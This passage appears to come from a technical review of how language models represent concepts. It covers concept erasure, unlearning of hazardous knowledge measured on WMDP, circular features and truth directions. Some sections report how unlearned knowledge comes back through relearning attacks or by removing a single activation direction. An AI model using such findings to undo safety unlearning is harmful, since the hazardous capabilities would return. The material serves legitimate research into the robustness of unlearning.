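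This lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.8. Adding a fixed vector gave almost the same toxicity (0.076) and a slightly higher perplexity (4.0). For gender in BERT activations, shifting by the mean difference changed an existing gender classifier's prediction in 99.97% of cases, and the decoder changed it in 99.92%.

We would expect the decoder to have a larger advantage if these concepts were strongly curved. At least for gender, the mean difference seems to be enough to change what a classifier predicts, even though non-linear classifiers can still recover gender after one direction is removed. Gender may therefore be encoded mostly along one direction, with weaker traces elsewhere.

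### Erased overall but readable within each class

Erasing a concept from the whole dataset sometimes makes it readable among inputs that share some other property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional leakage and proves that it can be unavoidable.

Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without one. A score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, and carries no other information about tubes. Its average is 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the rest. We can make the averages equal by lowering the score by 0.6 for every patient with a tube. But then patients with a collapsed lung score 0.4 if they have a tube and 1 if they don't. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the "erased" score perfectly separates those with a tube from those without.

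In the general argument, the covariance between activations and the concept is the sum of two parts. One is the average covariance within each diagnosis. The other comes from the diagnosis itself, and is present whenever the activations linearly encode the diagnosis and the diagnosis is associated with tubes. Linear guardedness requires the two parts to add up to zero, so if the second part is nonzero, the first must be nonzero too.

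Full statistical independence has the same problem. It can also leave conditional leakage when the concept and the task are unrelated. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent coin flips and the activation records only whether they match. The activation alone reveals nothing about *B*, but anyone who also knows *A* can work out *B* exactly.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, using the final activations of RAD-DINO, an image model trained on X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. After erasure, attackers who saw only the activations detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. This is lower than the 0.886 achieved by knowing only the diagnosis, so a simple audit would not reveal a problem. But attackers who also knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes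 among patients with the same diagnosis, with an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure.

Most of this leakage was non-linear, since a linear attacker given the diagnosis reached only 0.606. Part of the linear leakage came from estimating the eraser on different images from those attacked. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the attacked activations themselves, linear attackers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses. The conflict in the proof accounts for only a small part of the 0.771.

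Erasure also made the collapsed lungs harder to detect, lowering a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. A neural network's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so the information remained in a non-linear form. A variant called TC-LEACE, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis instead of overall, raised the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.865. It protected about as well against attackers who knew the diagnosis (0.767).

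This evidence rests on one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The researchers also tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, in photos of celebrities. After LEACE, linear attackers scored 0.54–0.55 on new photos, while neural networks scored 0.86–0.90. Most of these pairs were only weakly associated, so here too the leakage occurs mainly because LEACE guards only against linear attackers.

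Gender shows a similar pattern in the Bias in Bios dataset. In *LEACE*, a profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession at different rates, with a typical gap of 0.198. Erasing gender from the classifier's input activations reduced the gap to 0.084, but a new classifier trained on the edited activations had a gap of 0.158.

How much an eraser destroys also depends on how strongly the concept is associated with the task. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of African-American English among happy and sad tweets. When the shares were equal, lowering the accuracy of race predictions to 55% reduced sentiment accuracy by less than one point. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English, it reduced sentiment accuracy by 15 points. They attribute the larger loss to biased estimates of the dependence, but some loss is unavoidable. With that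 80/20 split and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, sentiment predictions that are independent of dialect can be at most 70% accurate. The same concept can therefore look easy or hard to separate from a task depending on the sample.

### Does the network use what is left?

A non-linear classifier may recover an erased concept because the concept was never a single direction, as with Wednesday on the circle of days. But it can also recover a concept that is a single direction. Suppose praise shifts the activations of every review by the same vector, and reviews with praise also vary more in length. After an eraser removes the shift, a classifier can still use length to guess which reviews contain praise, because very long and very short reviews are more likely to, even though the network might never use length this way.

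The classifier may also be inferring the concept from something the eraser was supposed to keep. In the toxicity experiment, the topic of a prompt alone predicted toxicity with 71% accuracy, when chance was 50%. Any activation that preserves the topic will therefore allow at least some recovery of toxicity.

Most of the erasure experiments here can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers trained separate classifiers on stored activations and never ran the rest of the network on the erased ones. The exception is *LEACE*, which removed part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT at a time and let the later layers continue. This damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. An older eraser called INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed 360 dimensions where LEACE removed 17, so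 much of that damage may have been unrelated to part of speech.

They then erased part of speech from every layer of larger models. Because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive, they fitted the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model uses linearly encoded information about part of speech.

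The size of the effect is less certain. A random subspace contains little of the activations' variance, so removing it changes them much less than erasing part of speech does. In three of the four models from Pythia, another open-weight family, the loss after erasure was higher than the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone, which suggests that the erasure disrupted more than grammar.

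No comparable experiment tests whether a network uses the non-linear remainder, but LEACE and the conditional decoder could be combined to do it. For gender, researchers could apply LEACE to a layer's activations and train the encoder and decoder on the result. The difference between decoding with "female" and "male" would then mainly affect what non-linear readers detect. The researchers would remove any part of this difference that a linear gender probe can detect, add the rest to the original activation, run the remaining layers and check whether the model switches between "he" and "she". As a control, they would make an equally large change, measured relative to the activations' normal variation, that doesn't affect the non-linear reader's prediction.

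If the pronouns change much more than in the control, the network uses the remainder, and gender isn't confined to the erased direction. If they don't, the non-linear reader has probably found a dependence that the network doesn't use. The researchers should then repeat the test with the linear part erased, because the network might use the remainder only when the stronger signal is missing. Even if the pronouns change, gender could lie in a flat subspace or along a curve. Steering from many starting points could distinguish the two.

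## What does unlearning change in a model's representations?

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights, using a forget set of documents that contain unwanted knowledge and a retain set that contains knowledge to keep. Erasing gender from activations instead requires a gender label for every input. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves like one trained without the forget set. Unlearning doesn't aim for linear guardedness, so the model may still recognise a question about viruses as long as it can't answer it.

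A body of knowledge may not have a single shape. Praise comes in degrees and the days of the week have an order, but virology is a collection of thousands of facts. A network may have a direction for "this text is about viruses", but that direction would represent the topic rather than the facts. Unlearning methods differ in what they assign a shape to. Representation misdirection needs only a target point, subspace methods need a flat set in which to make the change, and autoencoder methods need a list of atoms for the topic.

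Most of the experiments use WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25%.

### Pushing activations toward a vector

The best-known misdirection method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), from 2024. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, describe its loss, which in this report's notation is

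E_forget ‖*h* − *cu*‖² + *α* E_retain ‖*h* − *h*₀‖²

Here *h* is the activation in the model being trained, *h*₀ is the activation in the original model, *u* is a fixed random vector, *c* sets the target's distance from the origin, and *α* sets the importance of the retain set. The first term pulls every activation on the forget set toward the same point. The second keeps activations on the retain set where they were. The loss assumes only that the weights can learn to treat the two kinds of text differently, whatever the shape of the unwanted knowledge. KUDA, proposed by Fang and colleagues, pushes each activation away from its original position instead of toward a target point.

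Arditi and Chughtai removed one direction from the activations of a model unlearned with RMU and recovered much of the lost knowledge (cited in Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*). They suggested that the model had partly learned to detect hazardous prompts and add a large vector that overwrites the activation. If so, the direction would represent this disruption rather than the knowledge itself.

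If almost any vector can disrupt the activations, researchers can choose one with a known meaning. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target with *h*₀ + *cv*, where *v* is the normalised weight vector of a linear probe for a concept such as refusal. It also uses a vector from a probe that separates prompts that state a task, such as naming a country's capital, from prompts that don't.

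| Model | Target vector | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Side behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None (original model) | 58.7% | 63.8% | Refuses 3.8% of harmless instructions |
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 34.0% | 62.7% | Refuses 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal | 31.8% | 62.5% | Refuses 100% |
| Mistral-7B | None (original model) | 55.7% | 59.6% | Names the capital for 11.9% of countries, without being told the task |
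| Mistral-7B | Random | 25.6% | 53.7% | Names 7.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Country to capital | 26.6% | 55.9% | Names 70.4% |

The concept vector determined the side behaviour but made little difference to the forgetting. A direction from a probe was enough to produce the matching behaviour, which supports the weak form of the linear hypothesis for concepts like refusal. But a random vector removed about as much hazardous knowledge, so the result isn't evidence that such knowledge is a direction. Random vectors sometimes did harm too. After unlearning with one, Mistral answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of positive film reviews.

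The target does have to stay the same during training. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random vector at every step, WMDP accuracy in another model, Zephyr-7B, fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. This is because random vectors average to zero, so the average of the loss ‖*h* − (*h*₀ + *cu*)‖² over many of them is ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² plus a constant. That average is smallest when the activation doesn't move.

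Adding a concept vector while the model ran, without changing its weights, affected its truthfulness but didn't make it unlearn selectively. WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. This method makes the same change for a question about viruses as for one about history, whereas training on a forget set and a retain set teaches the model when to make the change.

But that training is imprecise. The harmless instructions that Llama refused weren't in the forget set, so a change meant for hazardous text had spread to ordinary requests. The retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles, which look little like instructions, and this may be why it didn't prevent the refusals. The model that refused every harmless instruction lost only 1.3 points on MMLU, so its score hardly reflected the problem.

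### Confining the change to a subspace

*ReGLU*, a method from Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, looks for directions in activation space that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. It restricts the change in a layer's weights to a product of two thin matrices, *BA*, so the change can only move the layer's output within a subspace of a few dimensions. To choose where that subspace starts, the method computes

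(1 − *β*) Cov_forget − *β* Cov_retain

and takes the directions in which this matrix is largest. Each Cov is the average of *hh*ᵀ over one set, so it measures how large the activations are in every direction.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates whose mean squares are 9 and 4 on the forget set and 16 and 1 on the retain set. Using the forget set alone, the method would pick the first coordinate. With *β* = 0.3, the weighted differences are 1.5 and 2.5, so it picks the second, where a change disturbs the retain set much less. During training, an extra penalty keeps the change perpendicular to the main directions of the retain set.

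In Zephyr-7B, *ReGLU* lowered average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6% to 35.1%. The same training loss without *ReGLU* lowered it to 47.7%, and the best rival method lowered it to 38.1%. The comparison included only versions that kept at least 95% of the original MMLU score. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions depended heavily on *β*, with 30.1% at *β* = 0.3 and 42.6% at *β* = 0.7.

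The number of dimensions mattered less. Accuracy was 30.5% with 8 dimensions, 27.9% with 16 and 28.4% with 32. The size of an effective change is weak evidence of the size of what it blocks, because RMU can suppress the same kind of knowledge by pushing activations toward a single point. The lowest accuracy, at 16 dimensions, therefore doesn't show that knowledge of cybersecurity occupies about 16 dimensions.

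*Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a subspace, but in the space of the model's weights, where each coordinate is one weight. Each retain example has a gradient *g*, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example changes with each weight. A small weight change *δ* alters that loss by about *g*·*δ*. If *g*·*δ* is zero for every retain example, the change has no first-order effect on the retain set. The method therefore removes from each forgetting update the part that lies in the span of the retain gradients. If the only retain gradient is (1, 0) and the forgetting update is (3, 4), the method applies (0, 4).

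A gradient measures weight changes and is a different kind of object from them, so projecting one onto the other requires an inner product, as with probes and steering vectors. Zhou and colleagues take theirs from the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes and already sets a scale for each weight. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the retain examples that supply the gradients. Adding the projection to a leading unlearning method improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31% on the same measure, but it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only 0.36%. The method makes a geometric claim only about the knowledge to keep and assumes nothing about how activations represent the unwanted knowledge.

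### Which changes survive relearning?

Unlearned models often regain the lost knowledge after a little further training, so researchers use this relearning to measure how robust the unlearning was. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*) trained unlearned models on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the other 20%, choosing the two parts to share as little information as possible. Unlearning with RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, and relearning raised it to 54.6%. The model could hardly have learned those answers from the other facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in its weights. Unlearning seems to have disrupted many facts in the same way, so relearning some of them could undo the disruption for all of them.

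To see where in activation space this happens, Xiao, Xu and colleagues computed the principal components of Llama's activations on the forget set, in order of variance. The first few accounted for most of it. The researchers then measured two quantities for each component *vₖ*, using the activation in the original model (*h*ₒ), after unlearning (*h*ᵤ) and after relearning (*h*ᵣ):

- The change ratio is |(*h*ᵤ − *h*ₒ)·*vₖ*| divided by the sum of the same quantity over all components. It is the component's share of the total change.
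- The recovery ratio is (*h*ᵤ − *h*ᵣ)·*vₖ* divided by (*h*ᵤ − *h*ₒ)·*vₖ*. It is 1 if relearning fully reverses the change and 0 if the change remains.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant (highest-variance) components of the representations. Relearning then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but the minor components recovered much less. The same pattern appeared with several unlearning losses.

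The researchers explain both results with a linear approximation of training. In this approximation, the average squared change along a component is proportional to its variance *σₖ*², apart from a small noise term. The recovery ratio after *T* steps of relearning is about 1 − exp(−*aσₖ*²*T*), where *a* is a constant. When a dominant component has recovered by 95%, a component with one hundredth of its variance has recovered by only 3%.

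The first result, like any claim based on variance, depends on the units, because stretching the layer's axes could change which components look dominant. If the squared change is proportional to the variance, every component moves by about the same amount relative to its normal spread. For example, a component with a standard deviation of 10 might move by 5, and one with a standard deviation of 1 by 0.5. The recovery ratio is less sensitive to units because it compares two changes along the same direction, but it is noisy for minor components because it divides by a very small change.

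Intervening is a better test. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which Xiao, Xu and colleagues built on these findings, subtracts the dominant part of each activation, which lies along the average activation and the next *K* − 1 principal components, before computing the unlearning loss. For RMU, the forgetting term becomes ‖*P*(*h*) − *cu*‖², where *P*(*h*) is what remains of the activation *h* after the subtraction. They also applied MCU to MLP Breaking, a loss that makes a layer's output perpendicular to its original output, and combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients.

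| Method (Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity) | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU barely helped RMU by itself here, although it helped more on a dataset of historical dates. With CIR, it narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after relearning from 17.0 to 5.7 points. Half of that improvement came from a higher score before relearning, which was originally below the level of guessing. Accuracy after relearning fell from 37.2% to 31.6%, which is a fairer measure of the benefit.

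In a control experiment, the researchers always subtracted 32 dimensions but varied which ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they subtracted the dominant components, 36.9% for the next 32 components and 37.6% for random directions. The last two figures are close to the 37.2% measured without MCU. So the variance of a direction affects how durable a change is, at least with this combination of methods.

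This result suggests that *ReGLU*'s changes might be easy to reverse, because they start in directions where activations on the forget set are large. But *ReGLU* also subtracts the retain set's covariance, which should exclude directions that are dominant in all text, and those may be the ones relearning restores most easily. Measuring *ReGLU*'s recovery ratios would show which effect is stronger.

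### Switching off atoms

Sparse autoencoders suggest a more literal kind of removal. If each activation is a sum of atoms and some atoms represent biology, setting their weights to zero should remove the biology. Farrell and colleagues tried this in 2024 on two small Google models, and it had no noticeable effect. For example, one atom was active on text about evolution and natural selection. With its weight set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer to a WMDP question a probability above 0.99. The model switched to a wrong answer, again with a probability above 0.99, only when they set the weight to about −20 wherever the atom was active.

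Zeroing atoms may fail because autoencoders often split a concept among several atoms, so others still carry the information, or because the reconstruction misses part of the concept. A large negative weight removes the component and also adds a vector pointing the opposite way, and the confident wrong answer looks more like the result of steering than of ignorance. In one of the two models, replacing the atoms' vectors with random ones worked just as well, as long as the original atoms still determined when to add them. Random vectors worked much worse in the other model, Gemma-2-2B.

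Using one atom affected only some of the questions, as we would expect if the knowledge consists of many separate parts. Using 10 to 20 atoms covered more topics, but at similar levels of forgetting it hurt performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the intervention method would have to improve.

About six months later, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got much better results from the same model and layer. They considered only questions that the original model answered correctly in every ordering of the options, and only settings that kept at least 99% of its score on selected MMLU questions. Their method lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for Farrell's method.

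The method makes two main changes. It selects atoms by comparing their average squared activation on the forget and retain sets, instead of how often each atom is active. It also adds a gate that measures the share of input tokens that activate any selected atom, and sets the atoms to a negative weight only if this share is higher than in 95% of the retain texts. Better selection alone lowered accuracy on the biology questions by 8% on average at the same strength. The gate allowed much stronger interventions without damaging the MMLU score. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing when to intervene, rather than from a better account of how the model represents biology.

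However, the atoms do carry relevant information. Muhamed and colleagues also chose 20 atoms just by searching their written descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity", and unlearning with those atoms still outperformed RMU.

These methods leave the knowledge in the weights. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) instead trained the weights so that chosen atoms became less active on the forget set while activations on the retain set stayed the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. With RMU, they fell to 34.5% and 67.8%. In Gemma-2-2B, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology slightly further than CRISP did (to 27.8%, against 29.7%), but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary biology more.

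RMU scored 50.0% in one comparison and 27.8% in a second, on closely related Gemma models. The researchers used different questions and allowed different side effects. In the second comparison, RMU lowered the MMLU score by 3.5 points, a drop that the 99% rule in the first would probably have excluded.

The atoms that CRISP suppressed mostly concerned viruses and the spread of disease, while those more active on the retain set concerned topics such as anatomy. This suggests that a body of knowledge is at least partly a collection of narrower topics that a model can separate. But the loss measures only how active the atoms are, so training could lower it by moving the information to directions that the autoencoder doesn't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain and that they haven't shown that the method withstands attempts to extract it.

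*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses atoms only for detection. Its method, ARIA, trains a linear classifier on how often and how strongly each atom is active, and replaces the model's response with "I don't know" when the classifier detects the forbidden topic. In Gemma-3-1B, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 32.2% to 0% with ARIA and to 25.7% with RMU. Guessing scores 25%, and ARIA scored lower only because "I don't know" never counts as correct. The original model was only about 7 points above guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove.

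One of the atoms that triggered ARIA was active on phrases such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The classifier had partly learned the style of the documents. Li and colleagues compared ARIA with methods that change weights. That comparison can't show whether the autoencoder itself helped, but running the same gate on a linear probe of the raw activations would show this.

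## When does a concept need more than one direction?

A model's knowledge of biology divides at least partly into narrower topics, such as viruses and anatomy, and each topic could have its own direction. Many concepts with several dimensions divide similarly. For instance, a network could store a position in a city as two one-dimensional concepts, one for each axis. Anyone who claims that a concept needs a plane or a curve therefore has to rule out such a division.

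### A test for concepts that do not divide

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a concept needs more than one direction. They treat a feature as a function that gives each relevant input a few coordinates. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits the coordinates into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, since knowing one gives little information about the other. If each dog breed has its own axis, no two breeds are active together, because a poodle isn't also a beagle.

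The idealised circle of seven days is irreducible. Identifying a day takes 2.81 bits, and the two coordinates share 1.95 bits even under the rotation that minimises this overlap. The days also cannot be split into two groups that each use only one coordinate, because a straight line passes through at most two of the seven days. With seven dog breeds on seven axes, by contrast, each axis is zero for six of the breeds.

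Real activations don't fit either definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the smallest amount of information that the coordinates share under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The first score depends on which axes count as perpendicular. If a network stored latitude and longitude along directions 45° apart, a rotation generally couldn't separate them, and the test would wrongly classify position as irreducible. The seven days don't have this problem, because independent coordinates would arrange the points in a grid, and seven points in a plane can't form a grid unless they all lie on one line.

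Researchers searched for irreducible features in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by grouping sparse autoencoder atoms that point in similar directions and scoring 1,000 groups for irreducibility. The groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and each formed a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. The researchers found few other examples they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

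### Does the model use the circle?

GPT-2 has the circles but can't calculate with days. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 8 of 49 correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B and 29 for Llama 3 8B. So finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it.

To test whether the two larger models use a circular representation of the day, Engels and colleagues changed the activation on the day's token. They fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to a circle, with day number *α* at the point (cos 2π*α*/7, sin 2π*α*/7). To change Monday to Friday, they set the activation's position on the circle to Friday's point and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a Friday prompt. It usually worked better than copying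 only the five principal components. Two numbers therefore contain nearly all the information about the day that the later layers use.

They also set the activation to points at other angles and distances from the centre, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But they recorded only the most likely answer, which would change in steps even if the ring were continuous, so this experiment can't distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate directions. A plot of activations in a late layer of Mistral favours a ring, because "very late on Monday" was closer to Tuesday along the circle and "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday. There was no intervention, so the plot doesn't show that the model uses the positions between days.

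### Can a circle count as linear?

A circle can still count as linear under Olah's definition in the Anthropic updates, which requires features to add together and scale with intensity. For the days of the week, scaling means each day is a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along Wednesday's ray makes the activation more strongly "Wednesday", and changing the day requires turning to another ray.

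Engels and colleagues' measurements fit this description. The first principal component of the day activations was an intensity that set the circle's radius, and the circle appeared only in the second and third components, so the whole was closer to a cone. They accept that their features are linear in Olah's sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Their results are evidence against the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

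Olah also explains why probes and steering vectors can work on such a feature. A researcher interested only in Wednesday can treat its ray as an ordinary direction. In this view, the whole feature is like a continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none more basic than the others.

A real counterexample would be a feature whose meaning changes with its size. The small recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers has such a feature, because the distance from the centre helps identify the position. Olah considers this kind of failure much more serious than a circle, because researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights.

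### Is truth one direction or two?

Truth also seemed to need a plane. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany", failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this failure with two directions. One, *t*_G, separates true from false statements in the same way for both kinds. The other, *t*_P, also separates them, but true and false swap sides for negated statements.

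A statement's activation is roughly an average plus *τt*_G + *τpt*_P, where *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction *t*_G + *t*_P. Its score for a true negated statement, relative to the average, is ‖*t*_G‖² − ‖*t*_P‖². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if *t*_G is longer, does no better than guessing if the lengths are equal, and gets every one wrong if *t*_P is longer.

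All three cases seem to occur within one model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, *t*_P explained about 38% and *t*_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers, *t*_G dominated. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4–10 almost always scored false negated statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), but by the middle layers they worked on both kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace seems to be a transitional stage in the model's processing.

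The truth subspace also fails Engels and colleagues' test. If half the statements are negated, *τ* and *τp* are independent, so the plane splits into two one-dimensional features, truth and truth multiplied by polarity. Separating them still helps detect lies. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier that does so detected 95% of lies in realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger concedes that *t*_G may be a combination of other features.

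Other evidence for a multidimensional truth concept is weaker. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the directions for "is true" and "is false" aren't opposites. Their effective rank was 1.73 with one type of probe and 1.93 with another, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean perpendicular directions. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, noise alone makes separately trained probes closer to perpendicular. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports several vectors that each affect a model's true-or-false judgements, but they may do so only through one component they share.

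### Why do representations curve?

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces the circles to the text that models learn from. The paper studies word embeddings, which depend only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. For two months, this frequency depends almost entirely on the time between them, so January and March occur near each other about as often as June and August do. The paper calls this translation symmetry.

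In a table of these frequencies, adjusted for how common each word is, each row is then the previous one shifted by one month. The embeddings represent the table's main eigenvectors, the patterns that only get rescaled when multiplied by the table. Because the rows are shifted copies of each other, these patterns are waves around the year. The slowest wave has a sine and a cosine version, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves add more pairs of coordinates.

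If the frequency falls exponentially with the time between months, the radius of the *n*th pair is proportional to 1/√(1 + *σ*²π²*n*²), where a larger *σ* means a slower fall. The second pair's radius is therefore always more than half the first's. With many evenly spaced words, the circle formed by the first pair accounts for at most 61% of the variance, and the curve also bends through many other dimensions. Erasing only the plane of that circle could leave a lot of information about the month, some of which a linear probe could read.

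Years don't wrap around, so the same theory predicts an open curve with ripples. A linear probe can still read the year from this curve, and it is more accurate when it can use more of the waves. The predicted shapes matched both the internal activations of a language model and embeddings trained on Wikipedia, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the circle still appeared in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the seasons. For example, "January" and "February" would both still occur near "snow", which is enough to place them close together.

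Curvature may also be useful to a model. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that bending a curve into more dimensions lets later layers read more functions of a concept linearly. Suppose a network stores a year *z* on a straight line. A linear score can only rise or fall along the line, so it can't peak at a year in the middle, such as 1950. If the network stores (*z*, *z*²) instead, the score 2*mz* − *z*² is linear in the two coordinates and peaks at *z* = *m*, for any year *m*.

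Their theory also explains how distances along the curve can reflect distances in the concept. They assume that each value of the concept has its own vector of length 1, and that the cosine between the vectors for two nearby values at distance *d* is about 1 − *sd*² for some constant *s*. The squared straight-line distance between the vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine, or about 2*sd*². A small step *d* in the concept is therefore a step of about √(2*s*)*d* in activation space. Adding up these steps makes the length along the curve proportional to the distance in the concept, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the 20th century's years along the fitted curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

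These two explanations are compatible, but GPT-2's circles of days and months fit the first better, since GPT-2 can't do the arithmetic that the circles would help with. Text statistics may explain the truth direction too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model that learned to separate true from false statements because true statements tended to occur with other true ones. By Karkada and colleagues' reasoning, a property with two values would need only one dimension, because the only pattern that distinguishes the two values is positive for one and negative for the other.

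### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether curves matter for a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B four tasks, with questions about days ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 over all prompts with that correct answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every average.

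They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. The square roots of these probabilities are the coordinates of a point at distance 1 from the origin, and the distance between two of these points is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the days, this curve was also a loop, because the model gave most of the probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbours.

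The researchers then compared steering along the activation curve with steering along the straight line between the same two averages. To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they took 50 points along each path and added up the distances from the output at each point to the nearest point on the output curve. This sum is the path's "energy". The distance between distributions *p* and *q* is −log Σ√(*pᵢqᵢ*), which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.35 between an even split over two days and certainty about one of them.

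In the reverse test, they chose a path along the output curve and, starting from the straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. They used *R*², where 1 is a perfect match, to score how closely the resulting activation path followed the activation curve.

| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances along the two curves | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
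| Correlation of straight-line activation distances with distances along the output curve | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Energy, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Energy, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse test, *R*² of the path found | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse test, *R*² of the straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The straight path had 2.8 times the energy of the curved one on average. It made probability jump on the other three tasks, as it did for the days. Manifold steering also worked in two dimensions. When the model learned from its prompt that 25 unrelated words formed a five-by-five grid, steering along a fitted surface changed either the row or the column without changing the other.

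Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three kinds of path as shortest paths under different metrics. A metric *G* gives a small step *δ* the length √(*δ*ᵀ*Gδ*):

- In the flat metric, *G* = *I*, a step has the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- In the density metric, *G* = *I*/(*αe*^(−*E*(*h*)) + *β*), where *e*^(−*E*(*h*)) is large if activations near *h* are common. Steps through unusual activations are longer, so the shortest path stays near the curve. The fitted spline approximates this path.
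- In the pullback metric, *G* = *J*ᵀ*gJ* + *εI*. The matrix *J* describes how the output changes with the activation, and *g* measures distance between outputs. Apart from the small constant *ε*, a step is as long as the change in output it causes.

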